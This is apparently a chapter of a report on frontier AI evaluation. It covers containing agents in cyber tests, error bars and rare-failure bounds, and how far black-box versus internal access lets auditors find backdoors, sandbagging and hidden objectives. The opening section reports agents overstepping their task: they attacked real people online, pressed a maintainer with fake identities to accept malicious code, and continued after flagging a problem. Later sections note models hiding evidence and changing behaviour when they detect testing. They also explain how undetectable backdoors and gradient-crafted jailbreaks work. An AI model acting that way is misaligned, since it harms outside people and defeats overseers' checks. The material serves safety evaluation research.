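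### Containing the model

An evaluator that switches off a model's safeguards and tells it to attack a network is responsible for where the attack goes. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

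In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they hadn't broken out of a sealed environment. CyberScoop identified this deliberate access as the critical difference from earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody had told the agents not to use it against real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs had all the instructions they needed and acted the same way.

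Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these counts are a poor guide to how often the models misbehave. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material left over from it, so the runs weren't independent. AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

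Anthropic stressed in a statement, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, that the prompts set no specific restrictions on internet use and that the conditions didn't represent any of its production models. This is a fair point about the risk to ordinary customers, but it is less reassuring about research settings, where evaluators and developers regularly run models without their usual safeguards.

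Anthropic had already had an incident in its own testing. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic said Claude had followed general instructions for a hacking exercise. In the prompt, Claude was told there was no internet access and was given no limits on what it could reach, so it treated the real systems it encountered as part of the exercise. The institute objects that Claude carried on after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. OpenAI's incident, which affected Hugging Face, led to the outside investigation in which METR took part.

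At both AISI and Anthropic, a prompt gave the agent false information about the test. Evaluators can prevent this error with little effort by checking every statement in the prompt against the actual setup and confirming that someone can solve the task as intended. AISI has added such checks and now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also building finer controls for its simulated networks and introducing monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. The July activity went unnoticed for three days, although AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

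In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports that its alignment tests now include impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents. Impossible tasks are useful because the model can only stop or overstep its boundaries. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is much less likely to overstep them than its recent models, but acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

Tighter containment can lower a capability score, because an agent that can't download a tool may fail where a real attacker would succeed. Evaluators can reduce this effect by putting common tools inside the test environment, and their report should mention any restriction that stopped a run. They also need to keep their logs where the agent can't alter them. METR argued in October that monitoring tools should be protected like critical security systems, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of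 misbehavior.

Evaluators also have to protect their own access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys. That key was for public models, but an evaluator may also hold keys to unreleased models with their safeguards off. The theft of one of those would be far more dangerous.

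## How many trials are enough, and what a clean result proves

Even a carefully run test only samples a model's behavior. Another 200 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score, and so might a second run on the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to calculate the likely size of these differences using methods from other sciences. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, objected that AI researchers usually put the highest score in bold without checking whether luck could explain it.

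### The margin of error on a score

Suppose a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly. The standard error measures how far that score would typically move if the evaluator drew a new set of questions. For answers that are either right or wrong, the formula is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 60% on 200 questions, it is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, in each direction, so it runs from 53% to 67%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n.

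The margin matters most when a score is close to a capability threshold. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, gives the example of a threshold of 25% correct and asks whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% risky. With 200 questions the margin is 6 points, so the test can't distinguish those two scores. The evaluator should decide in advance what to do if the interval includes the threshold. If a model counts as dangerous only when its whole interval is above the threshold, a developer benefits from a small, imprecise test. Requiring the whole interval to be below the threshold before the model counts as safe gives the developer a reason to pay for more questions.

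Miller's formula treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger set of similar ones. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, calls performance on that larger set "generalized accuracy" and performance on the test questions themselves "benchmark accuracy". Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the difference in generalized accuracy remains uncertain. Evaluators usually care more about generalized accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the 200 questions in the test.

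Asking each question several times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck in which questions the evaluator picked. In one of Miller's examples, with questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard, unlimited repeats would shrink a 7-point margin only to about 4. Miller also advises against lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier scores. This changes the behavior being tested and can widen the margin.

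The usual formula for error bars fails on very small tests. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack called The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. The formula puts its success rate between minus 9% and 29%, but a rate can't be negative. An exact calculation gives 0.3% to 45%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula usually makes error bars far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. It works well with thousands of questions, but few agent tests are that large.

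For small tests, Luettgau and colleagues recommend a hierarchical model, which estimates results on related tasks together so that each estimate uses some information from the others. The model also stops the largest set of questions from dominating an overall score. In their data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling every answer gives about 78%, while their model puts overall performance midway between the two subjects.

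The method requires the evaluator to state which results seemed plausible before testing, and with little data that choice can affect the answer. Luettgau and colleagues reply that other researchers can at least see and criticize the assumption. They also count two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is less convincing, because after ten attempts an interval can be wide enough to contain the results of much better and much worse models.

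### Questions that come in groups

Suppose the 200 questions are really 40 laboratory scenarios with five questions each. A model that misunderstands a scenario will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the fifth question adds less information than the first. The standard correction multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by:

1 + (m − 1)r

m is the number of questions in a group, and r is the correlation between answers in the same group. If r is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 2.2 and the margin of error by √2.2, from about 7 points to 10. The 200 questions give about as much precision as 91 independent ones.

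The size of the correction is hard to guess. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the uncorrected one. For another, it was only 10% larger. The correction also helps in planning a test, since 40 new scenarios usually add more information than five more questions on each old one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) uses earlier results to plan a test's precision in this way.

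Agent tests are an extreme case. Ten attempts at The Last Ones all use the same network, so they can show how reliably a model breaks into that network. No formula can turn those results into a success rate for company networks in general. Estimating that rate would require tests on many different networks, which are slow to build.

### Comparing two models

Two models should answer the same questions, because then a hard question counts against both. Suppose model A gets 120 of 200 right (60%) and model B gets 136 (68%). If they answered different sets of questions, the margin of error on the 8-point gap would be about 9 points, so luck could explain it.

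Now suppose both models answered the same set of questions. Both were right on 104 and both were wrong on 48, and those questions don't help show which model is better. Of the remaining 48, B alone was right on 32 and A alone on 16. The margin of error on the gap falls to less than 7 points, and the evaluator has reasonable evidence that B is better.

This calculation needs each model's result on every question. An evaluator who has only a percentage from a developer's system card has to use the wider margin, which still does not account for differences in prompts or budgets.

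Evaluators can also work out beforehand how many questions they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size d, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/d²

V is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. Miller sets V at 1/9 and finds that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, but this assumes the scores don't include the randomness of a single answer. With right-or-wrong answers like those of models A and B, V is about 0.23 and the test needs roughly 2,000 questions.

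Few evaluators can afford that many agent tasks, since a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. NAAIMES recommends this kind of calculation where possible but leaves open what testers with small budgets should prioritize. At a minimum, a report should state the smallest gap the test could probably have detected. Otherwise readers may take "no significant difference" to mean the models are equally capable.

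### What no failures proves

NAAIMES also advises choosing a statistic that fits the purpose, such as an average for typical performance or a worst case for risk. A model that behaves well on average can still do something disastrous once in 10,000 uses. The evaluator may never see that failure, so it is useful to estimate how common failures could be even when testing finds none.

Suppose the model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

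(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean 3,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the evaluator would need three million clean trials.

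The bound is a likely upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could well be zero. Regulatory guidance on drug safety calls for the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper in that field, warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect seem more common than it is. The rule also works for successes. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its completed runs, so its true success rate there is probably at least about 75%.

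The bound depends on how reliably failures are detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was before drawing any conclusion from "zero events". If an automatic grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles, from 0.3% to 0.6% in the example. An evaluator can measure the grader's miss rate by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many it catches.

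The bound on the failure rate is also weaker for smaller groups within the trials. If the 1,000 trials cover 20 languages equally, each language has only 50, and the bound for any one of them is 6%. Repeating prompts causes a similar problem. If the evaluator ran 50 prompts 20 times each, and the model either always or never fails on a given prompt, the 1,000 runs provide no more information than 50 trials.

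### Attackers who try again

A low failure rate per request can still leave a safeguard easy to defeat. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 35 tries and an 87% chance in 100. A claim that safeguards stop 98% of attacks is therefore almost meaningless unless the report also gives the number of tries and the time allowed. The report should also say whether the developer would have closed the attacker's account partway through. Closing accounts may reduce the risk more than a slightly better refusal rate would if it limits the attacker to five tries instead of 100.

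The table combines this formula with the rule of three to show the highest failure rate that a clean test does not rule out and what that rate would mean in use.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at a million uses | Chance of success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 | 0.03% |

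To show that an attacker's chance of success is below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 clean trials for each try the attacker gets. If the attacker gets 100 tries, the evaluator needs roughly 5,800 clean trials.

In practice, repeated attempts are seldom independent. If a model refuses a particular request every time, repeating it achieves nothing, and the formula overstates the risk. In NIST's data, models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but their results on repeated questions were much more consistent on one set than on the other. Evaluators can check consistency in a safeguard test by sending each attack many times instead of once.

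An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Someone who notices that one word triggers a refusal can leave it out next time, so the tenth try may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

### When the test doesn't resemble real use

These formulas assume that the test inputs resemble those the model will get in use. When testing for accidents, an evaluator can come close to this by drawing a random sample of real conversations, if the developer will share them. The sample goes out of date as people find new uses for the model. The formulas also don't hold if the model detects a test and behaves differently, even when the inputs are realistic.

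A bound estimated from random prompts doesn't hold under deliberate misuse. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past the safeguards. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it, and the evaluator would correctly report an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate in ordinary use. But an attacker can search for the one prompt that works and post it online, and then everyone who copies it succeeds. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise notes that jailbreaks can make a rare failure much more common.

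In a test against adversaries, it makes more sense to count attackers than prompts. Suppose ten teams of similar skill each spend a week on a model and all of them fail. They may have sent 100,000 prompts between them, but the evaluator has only ten independent results. At 95% confidence, the chance that the next such team would succeed could still be as high as 26%. This bound applies only to teams with similar skill, time and tools, and a popular model will attract many more than ten teams.

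### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Nobody can run a billion trials before a release, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from fewer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, starts from the fact that a single refusal reveals little. One prompt may draw a harmful answer once in 50 tries and another once in a billion, but the model will probably refuse both on the first try.

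The method measures the probability p that each test prompt produces the harmful behavior. It converts each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Extending the line gives a forecast of how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce the behavior.

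Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including test sets of only 100 prompts, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

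Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5, and in 75% of cases they were right about whether any prompt would produce the harmful behavior more than half the time.

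These results are promising for an evaluator who wants to know whether a clean test of 1,000 prompts would stay clean at 100,000, but they are weaker evidence about a public release. The largest forecasts covered 500,000 prompts, which a model used a million times a day would receive in half a day. Jones and colleagues think the method should extend further, but they didn't test that because finding the true answer would cost too much. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's replies.

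Other researchers make the rare event happen more often and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses this method, called importance sampling. The researchers sample from an altered model that fails more readily and weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100 tries and the original would give it once in 100 million, each occurrence counts as one millionth of a failure. The estimate will usually be too low if the altered model hardly ever produces some of the original's failures.

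*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate rare failures without altering the model. The method pauses partway through many replies and uses more of the remaining budget on those that seem to be heading toward a failure. It was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, but it relies on signals from inside the model, which an evaluator with black-box access can't see.

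*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* splits a rare event into a chain of more common steps. If a failure requires eight steps, and each happens one time in ten after the step before, all eight happen once in 100 million trials. An evaluator can estimate the probability of each step from a few hundred samples, although the errors in these estimates multiply.

An estimate this small is hard to check, because an evaluator who could observe enough failures to measure the rate directly wouldn't need the method. A sensible precaution is to try the method first on failures that happen about once in 10,000 uses, where plain sampling can still find the true rate. The evaluator can then report the method's error at that rate and how far below that rate the final estimate is.

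## What questions and answers alone can show, and what deeper access adds

Most of the tests in the earlier sections require only black-box access, meaning that evaluators can send a model inputs and read its outputs. With deeper access, they might also see the probabilities a model assigns to its words, inspect the numbers inside it as it runs, or read the company's records and talk to its staff. Developers are reluctant to grant this because a leak could expose their most valuable property. Evaluators who ask for deeper access should therefore know which questions they can't answer without it.

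### Levels of access

The EU's code of practice tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill this gap.

At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model and get its raw chain of thought, earlier checkpoints, a version without safety training, and a way to turn the filters off. The middle level adds output probabilities, the filters' result for each message, and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the evaluator picks. The highest level gives evaluators access to the whole model, so they can read and change its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They can also use its gradients, which show how a small change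 in one of those numbers would change the output.

Evaluators at the lowest level of access get the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards, while those at the highest also get the company's full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. Every level gives evaluators at least 20 business days to test. In practice, AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

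| What the evaluator gets | What it can check | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Whether a behavior occurs, how often it occurs on a given set of inputs, how models compare | Misuse of a model with its safeguards off |
| Chain of thought and output probabilities | Whether a wrong answer was a refusal or a lack of ability; more precise scores from fewer runs | Rivals working out details of the model's design |
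| Activations, gradients and weights | Whether the model holds information it doesn't express; whether further training brings out a hidden ability | Theft or reconstruction of the model |
| Training data, logs, documents and staff | Whether test questions were in the training data; what happened in an incident; whether safeguards match the company's description | Loss of trade secrets, exposure of personal data, lawsuits |

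Access to a model's output probabilities saves evaluators many repeated queries. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time, an evaluator who sees only the answers has to ask many times to estimate that rate, while one who sees the probabilities can often read it off after asking once.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tested a closed model with the highest level of access. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may change that. Government testers have had more than the minimum access when attacking safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI details of how their safeguards were built, a record of known weaknesses, and the scores their filters assigned to messages.

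A company can also give broad access of one kind while restricting another. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not test an explanation of its behavior by running it again.

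### What answers alone can establish

One successful run proves that a model can do something. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, evaluators could tell it had the ability without examining its activations. Black-box tests can also measure how often a model fails on a given set of inputs and compare two models' failure rates on the same set.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit should at least let auditors question the system and see its answers, because this produces concrete evidence about that specific system. The same test also works on models with very different designs. The results may still differ from how the system behaves in practice, because the company might release a different version or the model might recognize the test and change its behavior. Cen and Alur therefore overstate the method's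 reliability when they say the results are guaranteed to match.

Black-box tests are much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than that it has one, because a better prompt might reveal an ability the tests missed. They also reveal little about why a model answers as it does. A model that gives a wrong answer may not know the right one or may be withholding it, and the two cases call for different safeguards. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reliably show which is true, because language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how they reached them.

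Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders can't study the parts of a system separately. If a product refuses a dangerous request, the model may have declined or a filter may have blocked it. A product that relies entirely on its filter becomes dangerous as soon as someone gets around it. Turning the filters off solves this problem without any access to the model's internals, which is a good reason to include that option in the lowest level of access.

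### Searching for a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. A dishonest employee could plant one, and so could an outsider who tampers with the training data. If the trigger is a sequence of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible sequences. An evaluator trying a billion a second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to try them all.

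A backdoor is the hardest case, because many different inputs might set it off. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that if one test input in 1,000 does so, about 3,000 random queries give a 95% chance of finding it. The danger is greatest when triggers are rare in the tests but common in use, which can happen without any sabotage. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then driven in a snowy region.

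Suppose one test input in 10,000 sets off the harmful behavior, but half of the inputs in real use do. An evaluator who runs 1,000 random tests has about a 90% chance of never setting it off, and in that case the unsafe model and a safe one give identical results. Srivastava proved that for at least one of the two models, any estimate of the risk in real use will have an average error of at least:

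(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Here ε is the share of test inputs that are triggers, δ is their share in real use, and m is the number of tests. L is the extra harm from a triggered input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If L is 1, the minimum error in this example is about 11 percentage points, no matter how the evaluator analyzes the results.

Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case, where triggers are scattered as though at random and every untried input has the same small chance of being one. But such triggers also rarely come up in real use, so they do less harm. An attacker needs secret information to use a backdoor at will when testers almost never hit it.

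Srivastava proved that such backdoors are possible if there are functions that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can reverse. The proof requires that the evaluator can't compute the function, because an evaluator who could would be able to generate triggers. Access to the model's internals might let the evaluator compute it.

Srivastava also calculates how many samples an evaluator would need if it could read a model's activations, and finds that the number no longer depends on how rare triggers are in the tests. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of deeper access, because the evaluator in that calculation also gets samples from real use, where triggers are common. Those samples would help an evaluator with black-box access too.

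### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two results about classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for approving loans. The company secretly builds in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

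The first result uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the key. The sabotaged classifier checks each input for a hidden signature and changes its decision if it finds a valid one. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, so even with a clean copy of the classifier to compare, the tester couldn't feasibly find an input on which the two differ. This works for any classifier, provided nobody can forge the signatures in a realistic amount of time, an assumption that much of online security also depends on.

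The first result protects the backdoor only from testers who can't look inside the model. The second holds even against testers who have the weights and training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple ways of training a classifier. The saboteur follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that training starts from, which look random but conceal a key. No efficient program can distinguish the sabotaged classifier from one trained honestly, assuming certain problems are as hard as mathematicians believe. The proof for one method relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the proof for the other relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group in a random network.

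The first result implies that if the developer might be dishonest, no realistic number of questions and answers can show that a model has no backdoor. Neither result shows that anyone has put a backdoor this hard to detect into a language model, and the second doesn't cover the way developers train language models.

An evaluator who can supervise the training could supply the random numbers, which would defeat the second method. However, proving that a company carried out the whole training run correctly takes far more computation than the training does. Training the finished model further is less promising, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

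Saboteurs face limits too. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels on training examples. It proves that a defender with the weights can reconstruct the trigger rule from as many labeled examples as the attacker used, by repeating the attacker's training procedure on its own examples. The defender's copy can learn any rule the attacker's model could learn this way, so the attacker can't prevent reconstruction by choosing a more complex rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

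This is more useful after an attack than before one, because the defender already needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover detecting a backdoor that nobody has noticed. It also excludes backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights, as a dishonest developer could.

### What looking inside can add

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in 2024. One of their arguments is that gradients make it easier to attack a model's safeguards. An attacker with gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt would bring the model closer to complying, while an attacker without them has to guess. The calculated prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Researchers had already created such prompts on an open model and found that they also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An evaluator without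 gradients can use the same method, but can't be sure that prompts that work on the open model will also work on the closed one.

Activations can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With outputs alone, the evaluator can only look for pandering in conversations. With activations, it can train a small program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal state whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, the model may not represent the difference at all, in which case it can't pander to it. This is stronger evidence than a set of conversations that show no pandering, though the probe may have failed because the model stores the information in a form the probe can't detect.

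Editing a model's reasoning can help show why it acted as it did. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which deleting the model's remarks about being tested made covert misbehavior more common, and inserting such remarks made it less common. An evaluator who could only read the reasoning might notice that the remarks and the misbehavior were related, but not that the remarks influenced the misbehavior.

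Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access as a company's internal testers, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from this rule, but the argument for it is sound. If a company relies on a model's activations to conclude that the model is safe, an outsider can't properly check that conclusion without access to the activations.

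Access to training data can reveal problems that questioning the finished model would not reliably uncover. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Access to a company's internal test results lets outside evaluators focus their limited time on what the company didn't test.

### Searching for behavior that someone planted

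Researchers can test how much deeper access helps by planting a behavior in a model and seeing who finds it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not. The result favors deeper access, but we can't tell from it whether the weights or the data made the difference, and one team's failure is weak evidence of how often others would fail.

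That game included no innocent models that the teams could accuse by mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that did. Auditors had to identify which models were hiding their abilities. They could inspect activations from the start and later train the models as well. Training helped, but the auditors still misjudged most of the models. Some innocent models had odd habits that looked suspicious, which suggests that deeper access can also give an evaluator more ways to raise a false alarm.

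Black-box methods had the advantage in the largest comparison of this kind, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 56 models with planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one side in world politics, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behavior, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

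With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a second AI write many varied passages for the model to continue outside the usual chat format, where the model's training not to confess was less effective. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for one group of models and made almost no difference for another. One of these tools, intended to make the models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

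Part of the problem was the investigator agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues found often underused a tool, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even at the time, so a stronger investigator might learn more from activations. Even so, before negotiating for months over access to internals, evaluators should check that they have made full use of easier black-box methods, some of which need only an interface that accepts raw text.

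### Access compared with data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues compared the value of deeper access with that of more data and more computing power. They trained probes to carry out three simulated audits and varied how deep into the model each probe had access, how many queries it got and how many adjustable values it contained. They used the number of adjustable values as their measure of computing power.

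In the first audit, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for this and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For the larger probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, and an auditor who can already see those mainly needs more of them.

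The second audit tried to detect a developer who cheats by returning the model's answer to a different question from the one asked. Goyal and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

When the probe was given only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries, since a "yes" to one question looks the same as a "yes" to another. Adding the raw number behind each answer raised the score by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output (hidden layers are the stages of calculation between input and output) raised it by another 0.06. The hidden layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it preserves details of the question that later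 layers discard. Even with full access, the average probe scored only about 0.69, so it still made many mistakes.

The third audit used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. Goyal and colleagues counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

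| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |
| Maximum data and full access, tested on new kinds of lie | 0.67 |

One hidden layer was therefore worth slightly more than 30 times as many transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company could give an auditor most of the access needed for this task without opening the whole model. But the value of access varied between models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of one model might require too much or too little access to another.

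The last row of the table matters most for real audits, because an auditor won't know in advance what kind of lie to expect. The new kinds of lie included denying knowledge to a user with harmful aims and bluffing about the model's own character. On one kind, the probes performed close to chance for two of the models. Extra training transcripts often made the probes slightly worse at spotting new kinds of lie. The probes may partly have learned to recognize the effects of an instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for another reason.

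Even a high AUROC can be misleading, because it doesn't depend on how common lies are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of lies and 5% of honest replies, and one reply in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 replies, it would flag 90 lies and about 5,000 honest replies.

The simulations were also easier than a real audit. The classifiers in the first two had only five input features, and the researchers had correct labels for training their probes. Their charts of how the resources trade off show the run that did best on the test data, out of 64, and a real auditor couldn't tell which run that was. But better methods might achieve more with the same resources.

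Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another. Charnock and colleagues doubt this for dangerous capabilities, where they think time, information and model access can't replace each other. The experiments partly support both views. An auditor measuring fairness would benefit from accepting more queries instead of access to the model's internals, but an auditor who suspects that the company is swapping answers, and who sees only yes-or-no answers, would gain nothing from the exchange.

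### Protecting both sides' secrets

Companies have good reasons to refuse deeper access. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the model without paying to train it. Output probabilities reveal less, but researchers have used them to work out details of a model's internal structure. Training data may contain personal information protected by privacy law, or copyrighted work that could lead to lawsuits. A version of the model without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Arranging access also takes time from staff who are trying to release a product.

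Casper and colleagues reply that companies already trust their own employees with such secrets. Employees may even be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. This is a reasonable answer to worries about trade secrets, but it is less convincing about the weights, because every additional person or computer with access to them is another target for thieves.

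Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer hosting the tests on its own API can see every question. It could train its next model on them, and the evaluator cannot verify a promise not to record them. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, held back their fully private questions when they tested OpenAI's o3. But the developer also has a fair reason to monitor the tests, because it wants to make sure the evaluator stays within the agreed limits.

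The simplest solution is to have evaluators work on the company's premises, examining a model on the company's computers without taking a copy away. International nuclear inspectors have long worked at the sites they inspect, and METR's researchers now do the same at Anthropic. This arrangement protects the developer fairly well but gives the evaluator almost no protection.

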